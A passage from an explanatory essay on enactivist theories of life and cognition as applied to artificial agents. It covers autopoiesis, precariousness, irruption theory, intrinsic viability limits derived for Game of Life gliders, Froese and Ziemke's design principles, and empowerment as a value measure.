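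They proposed that a system is living if it is both autopoietic and cognitive. They also revised the definition of autopoiesis to require that the network regulate the boundary conditions it needs to continue existing. Bourgine's 2010 summary of a course on the subject repeats this definition and describes a general procedure for reproducing autopoiesis and cognition, in minimal form, in artificial systems. On this view, an engineer could work on the two separately and combine them later.

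Applied to Froese and Ziemke's rule about staying on one side of the table, the definition oddly implies that the robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although nothing about the robot itself had changed. They also object that the definition doesn't require a system to monitor how well it is meeting its constraint, even when the constraint is its own.

The original two rules are open to a similar objection. A fall might well break the robot, so the edge is not as arbitrary as a line across the middle. But standing still does the robot no harm. By forbidding it to rest, the designer exposes it to the only risk it faces. A bacterium, by contrast, would die if all its activity stopped.

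Bourgine and Stewart could accept much of this, since they wanted people to be able to extend their definition metaphorically to non-living systems. The objection shows that success on the table doesn't matter to the robot, but not that a system must have something at stake to be cognitive. Someone who thinks cognition consists in solving problems, whoever set them, can still count the robot as cognitive, but can't cite it as a machine with needs.

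The philosopher of science Michel Bitbol and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi looked for a position between these two in *Autopoiesis with or without Cognition* (2004). They distinguished two levels of cognition in a cell, using terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In assimilation, the cell takes in the substances it normally uses. In accommodation, it changes the pattern of its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. They compared a micro-organism with a vesicle that absorbs a single raw material and makes more of its own membrane from it. They argued that even the lowest level of cognition involves more than the vesicle's self-production, and concluded that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for life.

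According to Froese and Ziemke, Bitbol and Luisi count a cell's regulation of its exchanges with its surroundings as a kind of sensing and acting, so a cell could be cognitive without swimming. The table-top robot fails their test because it does not constitute its own identity, and the self-repairing membrane fails because its interactions with its surroundings are too limited. An artificial cell that produced itself and adjusted its metabolism to new conditions could pass.

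This is close to Di Paolo's position, and it fits the examples better than either extreme. If living and cognition are the same, as Maturana and Varela originally held, it is hard to say what a bacterium does that a self-repairing bubble does not. Under Bourgine and Stewart's definition, an experimenter can make a robot cognitive by writing a rule.

### Whether meaning changes what an organism does

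Tom Froese, who with Ziemke had done much to apply the enactive theory to machines, saw a different problem. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) agree that things are meaningful to living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. They remain sceptical that deep neural networks or cognitive robotics have solved the problem of meaning for machines. But they also think enactivists haven't explained how meaning could affect what an organism does. Here is the argument applied to a bacterium.

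1. Sugar binds to the bacterium's receptors, chemical signals pass through the cell, and the flagella turn one way or the other.
2. These physical steps are sufficient to produce the movement.
3. The bacterium would therefore swim in the same way whether or not the sugar meant anything to it.

Adding metabolism to the explanation doesn't help, because metabolism consists of more steps of the same kind. Philosophers of mind call this the problem of causal exclusion, and it arises for people too. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami borrow the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in Sid's brain is sufficient to make him climb, his wanting to climb seems to play no part in causing it.

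A common reply is that Sid's wanting is identical to the organization of his bodily processes, so whatever the organization causes, the wanting causes too. Froese and colleagues object that the organization alone then causes the behaviour. Something is an end, rather than a mere constraint on what happens, because it can be met or missed, and on this account that feature makes no difference to behaviour.

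Their objection is less decisive than it looks. If the wanting is the organization, the two aren't rival causes of the climb, just as water and H₂O aren't rival causes of a wet floor. The identity doesn't explain why this kind of organization should involve success and failure when a flame's organization does not. But Villalobos and Ward raised that question, and it is about whether norms exist, not whether they have effects.

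Froese and Taguchi instead propose that physical processes at the scale of living things don't fully determine what happens, which leaves room for meaning to make a difference. In a note to *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, they call this a small conceptual step for scientists who already deal with inherently unpredictable phenomena, but one with profound implications for our understanding of reality. Froese developed the proposal into irruption theory, in which an agent's motives affect its body in ways an observer can't trace to a physical cause.

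With Karelin and Ikegami, Froese set out a test for any such theory, the Participation Criterion. It must be possible in principle to distinguish, by measurement, a behaviour directed at an end from one that is not. Physiology must also not already explain the difference in its own terms, or the end would be superfluous again. These two demands seem to leave very little to measure, but Froese and colleagues suggest that unpredictability remains as a sign. If meaning, which we can't measure directly, changes what a body does, the body's processes should become harder to predict from their own past.

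A standard measure of this is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next observation given all the earlier ones. For a series of observations *X*₁, *X*₂, and so on, it is

*h* = lim H(*X*ₙ | *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ₋₁) as *n* → ∞,

where H stands for uncertainty in bits. A signal that alternates between 0 and 1 forever has an entropy rate of zero, because each value follows from the one before. A series of fair coin tosses has a rate of one bit per toss. Froese and colleagues conjecture that when meaning has more influence on an organism, recordings of its underlying processes will have a higher entropy rate and will be harder to compress.

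Froese and colleagues use the criterion to criticize theories that ground purposes in thermodynamics. Rod Swenson, for instance, holds that a system moves towards equilibrium by whichever available route produces entropy fastest. Yet organisms die if they reach equilibrium, and they store energy and put off using it. Swenson recognizes this, but Froese and colleagues find that his law alone can't distinguish the behaviour of organisms from that of a Bénard cell, a pattern of circulating currents that forms in a liquid heated from below. They think Terrence Deacon's "autogen", a model of molecules whose reactions build their own container, also doesn't meet the criterion in its present form.

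Irruption theory also has difficulties. Froese and colleagues argue that it is consistent with physics because, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the entire previous state of the universe doesn't determine the result of a measurement, and organisms might amplify such small differences. This leaves room for meaning to have an influence, but it isn't evidence that it has one. Radioactive decay is also unpredictable, and nobody thinks it serves a purpose. A rise in the entropy rate could also have ordinary causes, such as heat or a change in metabolism. Froese and colleagues concede that the processes in an organism are hard to separate in practice, and describe their suggestions as speculative.

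In *Irruption and Absorption* (2024), Froese added the reverse influence, from matter to mind, and linked it to more compressible activity. The addition completes the theory but makes it harder to test. If some mental events go with a rise in unpredictability and others with a fall, researchers have to specify beforehand which they expect. Otherwise any result will fit the theory.

Froese and colleagues say that an account cannot meet their criterion if it treats living systems as fully deterministic. By the same reasoning, a machine whose every step followed from its program and inputs could not act for the sake of an end, even if it built and repaired itself. Adding a random number generator would make the machine nondeterministic, but it would not give the machine an end to act for.

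### Bacteria and robots

If Villalobos and Ward's argument is sound, it counts against purposes in bacteria as much as in robots. If organization alone doesn't give rise to purposes, a cell gets none from its organization either. Barrett's doubt about whether being precarious amounts to valuing anything also applies to both. An enactivist therefore can't use these arguments to show that robots lack needs, because the enactivist case against robots depends on a contrast with organisms that do have needs.

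Barrett's other point, that enactivist norms only rule things out, is less damaging. Even if it is correct, a bacterium still has a need for sugar and lacks only richer values, which few people would attribute to it. Bourgine and Stewart count the bacterium as cognitive because it senses sugar and acts on what it senses. They also count the robot as cognitive, but not the self-repairing membrane. Froese and Taguchi accept that a bacterium's surroundings have meaning for it. But if physics fixes every movement the bacterium makes, and meaning is something beyond the physical process, then that meaning has no more effect on how the bacterium swims than a designer's purposes have on a robot once it is running.

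## What exactly is precariousness, and can it be calculated?

Enactivists use precariousness to distinguish bacteria from machines. A system is usually called precarious if it would cease to exist once it stopped maintaining itself, but that description also fits a candle flame. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2008) set out a stricter test, under which each process in the system must be one that would run down without the organization of the whole, in an otherwise equivalent physical situation.

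This proviso matters because almost anything stops if enough changes around it. Suppose a biochemist takes the reactions that build a bacterium's membrane out of the cell and keeps them in a tube, at the same temperature and with the same nutrients. The enzymes wear out, nothing in the tube replaces them, and the reactions stop. A car's alternator, by contrast, works as well on a test bench as in the car if something turns it. In Di Paolo's terms, the rest of the cell enables the membrane-building reactions, whereas the rest of the car only conditions what the alternator does.

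*Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) attributes a more demanding version to Di Paolo and Thompson, in which the entire system cannot exist if any of the enabling relations fails. Taken literally, this would exclude many organisms, because a bacterium with two enzymes for the same reaction can lose one and live. The earlier wording avoids this problem because it concerns only whether each process could continue without the network, which leaves open whether the network could survive losing a process.

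A candle flame may still meet the criterion, since the melting of the wax and the burning of the vapour depend on each other. Precariousness therefore excludes some systems but not all nonliving ones, and Di Paolo also requires adaptivity for sense-making.

### Breaking, running out and running down

A wine glass is easy to destroy, but it is not precarious, because it can last for centuries without doing anything. Things that decay by themselves are closer to being precarious. *Glamour muscles* (2023), a paper on what it takes for a machine to be embodied, lists whirlpools, soufflés and vulcanized rubber as things whose deterioration does not make them examples of living intelligence. A rubber band decays over the years, and nothing it does slows the decay.

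Running out of fuel is different again, because a car with an empty tank or a robot with a flat battery remains intact. Di Paolo points out that every system far from equilibrium needs material resources. He thinks organisms are special because their activity has to counteract the particular ways their own material breaks down. For example, a cell replaces its enzymes as they degrade, whereas a car uses petrol to move its pistons but not to replace them.

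Spores are an awkward case for this contrast. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, note that some cells can lie dormant with almost no metabolism, which makes it hard to tell whether they are still viable. If a spore stayed intact without upkeep, it would be no more precarious during that time than a parked car. An enactivist could reply that damage still builds up in a spore and that only a revived cell can repair it. In that case, whether something is precarious depends partly on the timescale over which it is judged.

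Di Paolo argues that precariousness does not fit the functionalist view that a mind depends on how its parts are organized and not on what they are made of. He defines precariousness as the impermanence of whatever properties a material has, which is not a positive property that another material could reproduce. Although this seems to rule out precarious software, impermanence could also be a feature of an artificial world with its own rules, and Di Paolo later helped to examine such a case.

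### Three kinds of fragility

Di Paolo objected in *Extended Life* that self-sustaining patterns in cellular automata are not precarious if the relevant processes are the rules that update the cells, because those rules operate whether or not the pattern is there. Beer and Di Paolo (2023) examined the question more closely in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, using a pattern called a glider. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had already studied gliders for almost two decades as a simple model of an individual.

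Gliders occur in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell of a square grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells update together:

- a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off;
- a cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays off.

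A glider has five on-cells. Here is one on part of an otherwise empty grid, with the same part of the grid one step later:

```
now            next
. . . . .      . . . . .
. . # . .      . . . . .
. . . # .      . # . # .
. # # # .      . . # # .
. . . . .      . . # . .
```

Two cells have turned off, two have turned on and three have stayed on. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and to the right. The glider is therefore a form that moves through the cells, much as an organism keeps its form while its matter changes.

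Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge and can therefore disintegrate without upkeep.

Systemic fragility concerns the system as a whole. A video game character may "die" when its health points reach zero, but the programmer defined the character as an object and wrote the rule that removes it. The Game of Life has a built-in grid and update rules, but no rule about gliders. A glider exists only while the cells keep forming the right pattern, and if they stop, the grid continues without it.

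Whether a glider has processual fragility, which concerns its component processes, depends largely on what counts as a process. The rule that three on-neighbours switch a cell on is built in and needs no upkeep. Each occurrence of the rule, however, needs three on-cells in the right places, and the glider's previous step put them there. Di Paolo's earlier objection therefore applies to the rule but not to its occurrences. A bacterium doesn't maintain the laws of chemistry either, so it seems fair to treat the rules as the glider's physics, as Beer does. But a bacterium builds the enzymes that determine which reactions happen quickly, and a glider builds nothing comparable.

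*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* describes experiments on growing neural cellular automata, grids whose cells jointly grow a shape and repair it after damage. The cells keep making small updates after the shape has formed. When experimenters suppress these updates, the shape recovers less well from damage. The paper treats this as an analogue of precariousness, but the analogy is only partial, since recovering less well is not the same as ceasing to exist.

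Thermodynamic fragility is the tendency of matter and energy to degrade. A bacterium's molecules break down spontaneously, and it must use energy to replace them. An isolated on-cell also turns off at the next step, which looks a little like decay. But the glider uses no energy to update, and on an empty grid it would travel forever. The computer running the game needs electricity, but nothing the glider does helps to supply it.

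### Limits that nobody sets

If a glider can fall apart, it should be possible to work out exactly when. Most models of living things do not derive the conditions for death. McShaffrey and colleagues describe a simulation of *E. coli* in which a cell dies once a hole in its wall exceeds a critical size, and tumour models in which tissue dies when oxygen falls below a threshold. These are extrinsic viability constraints because the modellers chose the thresholds, usually based on experiments. An intrinsic constraint must follow from the network of processes that keeps regenerating the individual.

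Experimenters also work mostly with extrinsic limits, because they measure signs of death rather than death itself. Biologists once thought that a cell was bound to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, became porous. According to McShaffrey and colleagues, later work found that a cell can recover if enough of its mitochondria survive. The threshold was the biologists' best estimate of the cell's limit.

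In 2024, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul calculated an intrinsic limit for the glider in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for any emergent individual before. They count the glider as 22 cells, made up of its five on-cells and the layer of off-cells around them, which acts as its boundary. The derivation has four steps.

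1. **Find the processes and what depends on what.** A process takes a cell and its eight neighbours and produces the cell's next state. It can switch the cell on, switch it off, keep it on or keep it off. The result is then an input to processes at the next step, and this is what Beer and colleagues call a dependency. At the glider's edge the result may vary with cells outside it, so they use "partial" processes that leave those cells unspecified. The complete network has 352 processes and 5,912 dependencies. Nothing in the network depends on 32 of the processes, which produce "waste" that the glider leaves behind, so these lie outside the closure.
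2. **Recover the shapes.** The dependencies restrict which processes can be next to each other. An algorithm fits them together like a jigsaw puzzle and arrives at sixteen arrangements, which are the glider's two forms in each of four orientations and two mirror images. Sixteen arrangements of 22 cells account for the 352 processes.
3. **Map the changes the glider can survive.** Grouping the dependencies between each pair of arrangements gives a graph of the possible transitions. The surroundings that preserve the glider fall into six classes, according to the transition they cause. Beer had found the same graph ten years earlier, in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, by testing the possible surroundings exhaustively.
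4. **Separate survival from destruction.** Any surroundings that do not appear in the graph destroy the glider. Beer and colleagues apply this to blocks of 78 cells, which contain the glider, its immediate surroundings and a further layer. They need the further layer because the glider moves into cells whose next states depend partly on it.

The drawing above shows how small the difference can be. The fourth cell in the second row is off and belongs to the glider's boundary. Two of its neighbours are on, and its only neighbour outside the glider is the top right corner cell. If that corner cell were on, the boundary cell would have three on-neighbours and turn on. That would destroy the glider, because the boundary cell must be off in the next glider's boundary. An on-cell in the top left corner would do no harm, because it would turn off without switching anything on.

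A block of 78 cells has 2⁷⁸ possible configurations, about 302 sextillion. Beer and colleagues counted how many have a glider in the middle and what happens to it:

| Configuration | Number |
|---|---|
| Glider that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| Glider that perishes at the next step | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider in the middle | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

About one in 786 configurations containing a glider lets it survive. This fraction counts every configuration equally, so on average half of the surrounding cells are on, which is very crowded for a glider. How long gliders last in practice depends on what they meet, so the fraction does not imply that they usually last only one step. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer tracked the density of gliders on grids that started at random and explained its changes by the rates at which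 gliders form, persist and break up.

Beer and colleagues derived which surroundings are fatal to the glider from the rules and the glider's organization, without choosing them or involving any chemistry. This answers a common suspicion that "intrinsic limits" are only limits an observer finds important. The result also differs from the usual picture of a few vital quantities that must stay within fixed ranges, because the cells that matter to the glider's survival change from step to step, and some of them are outside it.

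The limits still depend partly on the observer. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the organization as the end of the glider, and they point out that the limits would have been different if they had counted a glider as surviving when it re-formed immediately afterwards. The limits are exact only once somebody has decided what counts as the same individual, and that decision is harder for real cells. McShaffrey and colleagues mention neutrophils, white blood cells that remain active for a while after expelling their own DNA to trap microbes.

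### Having limits without monitoring them

This kind of precariousness means that the glider can be destroyed, but it doesn't give the glider a way to protect itself. The glider responds to its own state and its immediate surroundings, but not to the next layer of cells, which also affects whether it survives. Beer and colleagues therefore doubt the account of adaptivity in which an organism senses its limits of viability and responds to them. Earlier work by Beer and others had shown that a system can stay viable without sensing these limits, or even the vital quantities themselves, if it can sense a good enough substitute. Relying on a substitute, as a bacterium does when it follows sugar, can be more fragile.

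A second mismatch is that a glider cannot reach its boundary and come back. A system can do this when a modeller imposes the limit, as when a body cools to the edge of a permitted range and then warms up again. But a glider configuration counts as being on the boundary only because the next step destroys the glider, so Di Paolo's description of a bad tendency turning into a good one has no obvious application there.

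Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, an honours thesis that Beer supervised, objects more generally that intrinsic limits already reflect everything a system can do. Suppose that the imaginary cell with a limit of 10 units of nutrient is down to 29, is losing one a minute and has begun to tumble. If we ignore the tumbling, we will calculate that the cell has 19 minutes to live, but if we include the tumbling and know that there is richer water nearby, we will find that it was never going to die. Gaul argues that such a cell was on an adaptive course from the start, and that it seems to switch from a fatal course to a safe one only if an observer has divided it into a regulator and the system being regulated.

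Gaul is right that the danger exists only relative to such a division, but the division need not be arbitrary. A biologist can compare the cell with a mutant that cannot tumble and see which one dies. If only the mutant dies, then the first cell would have died without its tumbling mechanism, and this is a fact about the cell even though the biologist chose which mechanism to ask about. Adaptivity can therefore still explain how cells survive. But the comparison does not show that the cell itself distinguishes between what is happening and what would have happened, which Di Paolo's account of evaluation seems to require.

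In place of adaptivity, Gaul proposes that "good" and "bad" are abstractions from what a system does, given what its organization allows it to do. On this view, low nutrient levels are bad for *E. coli* because it avoids them. Gaul also thinks that any autopoietic system has a meaningful perspective, because it sorts its surroundings by how it responds to them. The glider would then have one too, since it sorts the surroundings it can survive into six classes. But it does nothing to obtain one class rather than another, so even if this sorting counts as meaning, it is not enough to support a claim that the glider needs anything.

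Researchers are a long way from calculating such limits for a bacterium. Gaul extended the theory to Larger than Life, a family of automata with bigger neighbourhoods, and to RealLife, a version in continuous space. McShaffrey and colleagues suggest simulated protocells as a further step. They add that even with a complete simulation of a real cell, it would be unclear how finely to divide the cell into processes, or which processes are fundamental.

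### Essential variables from a system's dynamics

A proposal from October 2026 takes a different route, which does not require a complete list of processes. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, starts from how responsive a system is. Let *y* stand for its actions and *w* for its parameters, the adjustable quantities that shape its behaviour, such as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. The parameter Jacobian *J* is a table of the derivatives ∂*yᵢ*/∂*wⱼ*, which give the effect of a small change in each parameter on each action. Its overall size is

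‖*J*‖ = √(Σ (∂*yᵢ*/∂*wⱼ*)²).

Balduzzi calls the states in which this is zero the terminal set. In those states none of the system's actions responds any more, and for an organism this is roughly death. An essential variable is then a quantity within the system that meets three conditions:

1. The system's actions affect it.
2. It affects λ = log ‖*J*‖, either directly or through other quantities in the system.
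3. Under at least one of the available actions, it changes in a way that moves the system towards the terminal set.

The term "essential variables" comes from Ashby. Modellers have usually chosen these variables by hand, but Balduzzi's conditions identify them from the system's dynamics. A system is self-sustaining if at least one of its variables meets these conditions.

The logarithm also provides the degrees of better and worse that autopoiesis lacks. In Balduzzi's model of a body, an energy reserve *E* scales all activity by a factor *E*/(*E* + *E*₀). If *E*₀ is 10 and nothing else changes, a fall in the reserve from 90 to 81 lowers the factor from 0.90 to 0.89 and λ by about 0.01. A fall from 10 to 1 lowers the factor from 0.50 to 0.09 and λ by about 1.7. The same loss of nine units therefore lowers λ roughly 150 times as much when the reserve is nearly empty. Balduzzi also identifies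 feeling good or bad with changes in λ that come through the system's internal signals. This is a further hypothesis, and one can accept the definition of essential variables without it.

Under this definition, a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text, are not essential variables. Damage to enough of them would leave the model unable to respond, but Balduzzi argues that exposure to damage is not sufficient. Like the wine glass, the model neither avoids the damage nor repairs it. This conclusion depends on what the model can do, not on what it is made of, so it would need reconsidering if a model could act to protect or restore its own weights.

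Someone still has to decide what counts as the system, which of its outputs are actions, and over what period to measure them. Read literally, the conditions also seem to cover a robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its charging dock. Its actions affect its charge, its charge affects whether it can respond at all, and the charge runs down if it keeps cleaning. Balduzzi means to exclude machines with an external power supply, but a robot that drives to its charger is not obviously more dependent on outside energy than a bacterium that swims toward sugar.

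Di Paolo's reply about what happens at the limit also applies to Balduzzi's terminal set, because the set marks only a loss of responsiveness, from which a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery can recover. In Balduzzi's model of a body, a system that enters the terminal set never leaves it, but the definition of an essential variable does not require this. To capture precariousness in Di Paolo's sense, the definition would also have to require that the processes that make up the system run down when its activity stops.

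## What did Froese and Ziemke require of an artificial agent?

Knowing when a system would cease to exist does not tell an engineer how to build one that maintains itself. Froese and Ziemke made the fullest attempt to turn enactivist theory into advice for engineers. They wrote for researchers in embodied AI, the field that developed around Brooks's robots from the late 1980s and treats intelligence as dependent on a body acting in the world.

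### What sensors and motors leave out

Embodied AI began partly as an answer to the frame problem, the problem of how a machine can tell which of countless facts matter to what it is doing. After every change in a room, a robot that reasons from a stored description has to work out which parts of the description still hold. Brooks's robots had no internal model, so they sensed the room again as they moved, and each movement changed what they sensed next. Froese and Ziemke agree that this made robots more robust and flexible, and they think this kind of loop between sensing and moving is necessary for having goals.

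Froese and Ziemke denied that having a body is enough to make things matter to an artificial agent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had wondered in 1997 whether his field had missed some general truth about living systems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose criticism of early AI had inspired many roboticists, called their work a failure because nothing in a robot's surroundings was significant to the robot. He thought that solving this would require a detailed model of a human body and its motivations, which he considered hopeless to attempt. Froese and Ziemke agreed about the problem but rejected this solution, because even a perfect copy of a body would not explain why having that body makes things matter. They looked instead for the conditions that any agent must meet, hoping that something far simpler than a human could meet them.

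Froese and Ziemke argue that giving a robot a value system only makes the route from its sensors to its motors more complicated. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues had included such a system, which tells the robot whether its actions were good or bad, in their design principles for embodied AI. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs of this sort, which are supposed to stand for hunger and thirst. Both inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke object that saying the robot wants to drink is a metaphor at best and misleading at worst. The controller receives two numbers whose meaning is supplied by an observer, and it would respond in the same way if Parisi had called them "red" and "blue".

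Dreyfus had used a similar argument against AI programs made of facts and rules. He argued that a fact means nothing by itself to a program, and that adding a second fact about which facts are relevant only adds another meaningless one. Froese and Ziemke extend the argument from written rules to numerical inputs.

Froese and Ziemke are right that the label "hunger" is arbitrary in Parisi's robot, but that alone doesn't explain why the robot has no need for food. An animal's hunger also reaches its brain as chemical and electrical signals, which would work equally well under other names. Presumably, one of them is a hunger signal because it varies with the food in the body and helps keep the animal fed. If an engineer connected Parisi's input to a store that the robot really uses up, the word "hunger" would no longer be arbitrary. To explain why the robot still wouldn't need food, Froese and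 Ziemke have to rely on Jonas's point that it goes on existing whether it eats or not.

### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke propose two principles, which correspond to constitutive autonomy and adaptivity:

- **Autonomy.** An artificial agent "must be capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of description".
- **Adaptivity.** It must also be able to "actively regulate its ongoing sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint".

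The autonomy principle is meant to replace Pfeifer's value system. The engineer arranges for the agent to produce itself, rather than installing values in it, and the agent's values follow from what it must do to keep existing.

Froese and Ziemke deliberately left "viability constraint" vague in the adaptivity principle. If a designer may choose the constraint, a robot can satisfy this principle without satisfying the autonomy principle, and researchers can study regulation by itself. Beer had defended a similar simplification, arguing that an agent behaves only while it is alive, so a modeller can take its self-production for granted and represent death as a state after which it can do nothing more. On the stricter reading, which sense-making requires, the constraint has to follow from the agent's own organization, so an agent can't satisfy the adaptivity principle without also satisfying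 the autonomy principle.

Froese and Ziemke call the autonomy principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. The name recalls the hard problem of consciousness, but the difficulty is practical. The principle seems to rule out both of the usual ways to make a robot. When an engineer designs a robot directly, the engineer chooses and joins its parts, and so determines what the robot is. Artificial evolution, in which a program generates many controllers and repeatedly varies the most successful, gives the engineer less influence over behaviour. But someone still has to specify what counts as one candidate before the program can score it. Thompson makes the same point about natural selection, which needs organisms that reproduce and so can't explain how matter first comes to be organized as an individual.

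What remains is what they call engineering second-order emergence. In embodied AI, an engineer builds an agent, and its behaviour emerges when it meets its surroundings. Here the engineer starts one stage earlier:

1. The designer sets up an environment, for instance by choosing substances and the rates at which they react.
2. An agent forms in that environment and keeps itself going.
3. The agent's dealings with the environment give rise to the behaviour that the designer wanted.

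Froese and Ziemke want the designer to influence the agent only indirectly, by working on its environment. This is sensible advice as long as nobody knows how to assemble a self-producing system by hand, but it is harder to defend as a condition for an agent's goals being its own. A chemist who knows exactly what will form in a flask determines the result as surely as one who assembles it, and a cell assembled molecule by molecule would then keep itself going like any other cell.

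Froese and Ziemke also expect a practical benefit, which they call "holistic robustness", from a system that keeps producing its whole organization. A robot that regulates its temperature overheats if the regulating mechanism breaks, because nothing protects that mechanism. A system that keeps producing its whole organization also maintains its regulating mechanisms.

### Six types of system

Froese and Ziemke sort artificial systems by whether they exist regardless of what they do (Type I) or only through what they do (Type II). Each type has three grades, according to how the system deals with its surroundings.

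| Type | Produces itself? | Dealings with its surroundings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | No | Very few | An expert system, which answers questions from stored rules |
| Ib | No | Senses and moves | Brooks's robots |
| Ic | No | Regulates its sensing and moving, within limits imposed from outside | A simulated robot that can shut off its own light sensors |
| IIa | Yes | Very few | Bourgine and Stewart's self-repairing membrane |
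| IIb | Yes | Senses and moves | A simulated cell that moves towards the material it is made from |
| IIc | Yes | Regulates its sensing and moving, within limits that follow from its own organization | None known in 2009 |

Two simulated robots illustrate the boundary between Ib and Ic. Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved a robot to balance a pole and let evolution add a fixed correction to its angle sensor. The correction helped evolution find good solutions, but the robot could not change it during its life, so the robot was not regulating anything. Iizuka and Ikegami evolved a robot that approached or avoided lights according to how fast they flickered. Its network contained a "gate" that could cut off input from the sensors, and the network's internal activity helped determine whether the gate was open. This robot regulated its own sensing, but the experimenters set the standard by selecting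 it for telling the lights apart. Experimenters also set the standard for robots with homeostatic neurons, which rewire themselves when their activity leaves a preset range.

Type IIa is of interest, though it may look meagre, because a living bacterium comes close to it. *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside aphids, where it gets what it needs from surroundings that hardly change, and it has lost most of its ability to act or adapt.

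*E. coli* would fit Type IIc because it has separate machinery for sensing and swimming, built by its own metabolism. Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that did the same. They suggested starting from the simulated cell in the table, which moves towards its raw material faster when it is round, and is rounder when its membrane loses pieces more quickly. If the cell could control that rate of loss, it would regulate its own movement. They could not say under what conditions such control would arise without somebody adding it. Brooks had advised roboticists to begin with insects, but Froese and Ziemke concluded that even insects were too ambitious and that roboticists should begin with bacteria.

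### Where the requirements are loose

Froese and Ziemke require the autonomy principle to hold only "at some level of description", because a system that doesn't look autonomous under one description may turn out to be autonomous under another. They were thinking of robots like EcoBot-II, which runs on electricity from microbes that digest the food it is given. Such a robot does not produce itself, but if it gathered all its own food, its foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power its foraging. Froese and Ziemke suggest that this loop could be an autonomous system even though the robot is not.

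The principle is easier to satisfy than it sounds, since one suitable description is enough. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that even a physical Turing machine, a basic computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, meets two classical enactivist criteria for autonomy, operational closure and structural determinism. They also suggest briefly that someone could design a precarious Turing machine.

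An enactivist can reply that closure was never enough without precariousness, and that an observer's choice of description can't create either. This seems right, but it doesn't currently help an engineer much. Froese and Ziemke admit that researchers have neither the tools nor the theory to recognize an autonomous system in a robot's dynamics. A cell's membrane shows them where to look, but a pattern of movement has no membrane, and it isn't even clear what would count as one of its processes.

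These needs might also belong to something other than the robot. If the foraging loop would cease to exist without food, then food is good for the loop, and the robot remains the same robot after the loop stops. A machine could therefore take part in something that satisfies the principle without having any needs itself.

Froese and Ziemke use simulations to work out what a complicated theory implies, much as a philosopher uses a thought experiment. They say they are not trying to replicate natural agency. They note that enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous, and they leave laboratory chemistry mostly aside because it produces actual instances rather than models.

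That is a reasonable aim for a scientific programme, but it changes how to read the table. The principles state what an agent would need to have goals of its own. The membrane and the cell listed under Type II are models of such agents, and "yes" in their rows means that the model represents something that produces itself. So when Froese and Ziemke call the moving cell a minimal model of intrinsic purpose, they are not claiming that a computer running the simulation contains anything with a purpose.

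### Replacing designed values with empowerment

Few engineers have managed to follow the autonomy principle. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, report that agents which physically produce themselves have proved difficult to design, so researchers have turned to self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving instead. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, kept both principles and looked for a value function whose content no designer would have to specify.

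Their candidate is empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In *Empowerment* (2013) it is defined as the greatest amount of information that could flow from an agent's actions to what it senses later. For an agent in state *s* that chooses an action *A* and then receives the input *S*′, it is

*E*(*s*) = max [H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*)],

where H is again uncertainty in bits and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the available actions. The first term is how uncertain the next input is, and the second is how uncertain it remains once the action is known. The difference is the part of the input that the agent controls. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could bring about and not what it actually does.

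Suppose that a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, and that it can sense its position. If nothing is random, its empowerment over one step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results it can tell apart:

- On open floor there are five results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.
- In a corner, two of the moves are blocked and have the same result as staying put. That leaves three results, or about 1.6 bits.
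- If the robot is stuck or switched off, there is only one result, and its empowerment is zero.

Empowerment is also zero if the motors work but the position sensor has failed, because the robot can no longer detect any difference it makes.

Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the boundary of viability. An agent that stays above zero preserves its ability to stay there. They compare this circularity to autopoiesis and conclude that such an agent is organizationally closed. Since empowerment comes in degrees, it also lets the agent tell better situations from worse ones, as the adaptivity principle requires. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximized their empowerment kept themselves going even when energy was very scarce. The programmers needed no separate rule to penalize death, because a dead agent's actions have no effect and its empowerment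 is therefore zero.

This improves on Parisi's robot because nobody has to decide that one input stands for hunger. The value of a situation depends on the agent's own sensors and motors and on what it can do with them there. The same formula works for any body, and it still applies if the body changes.

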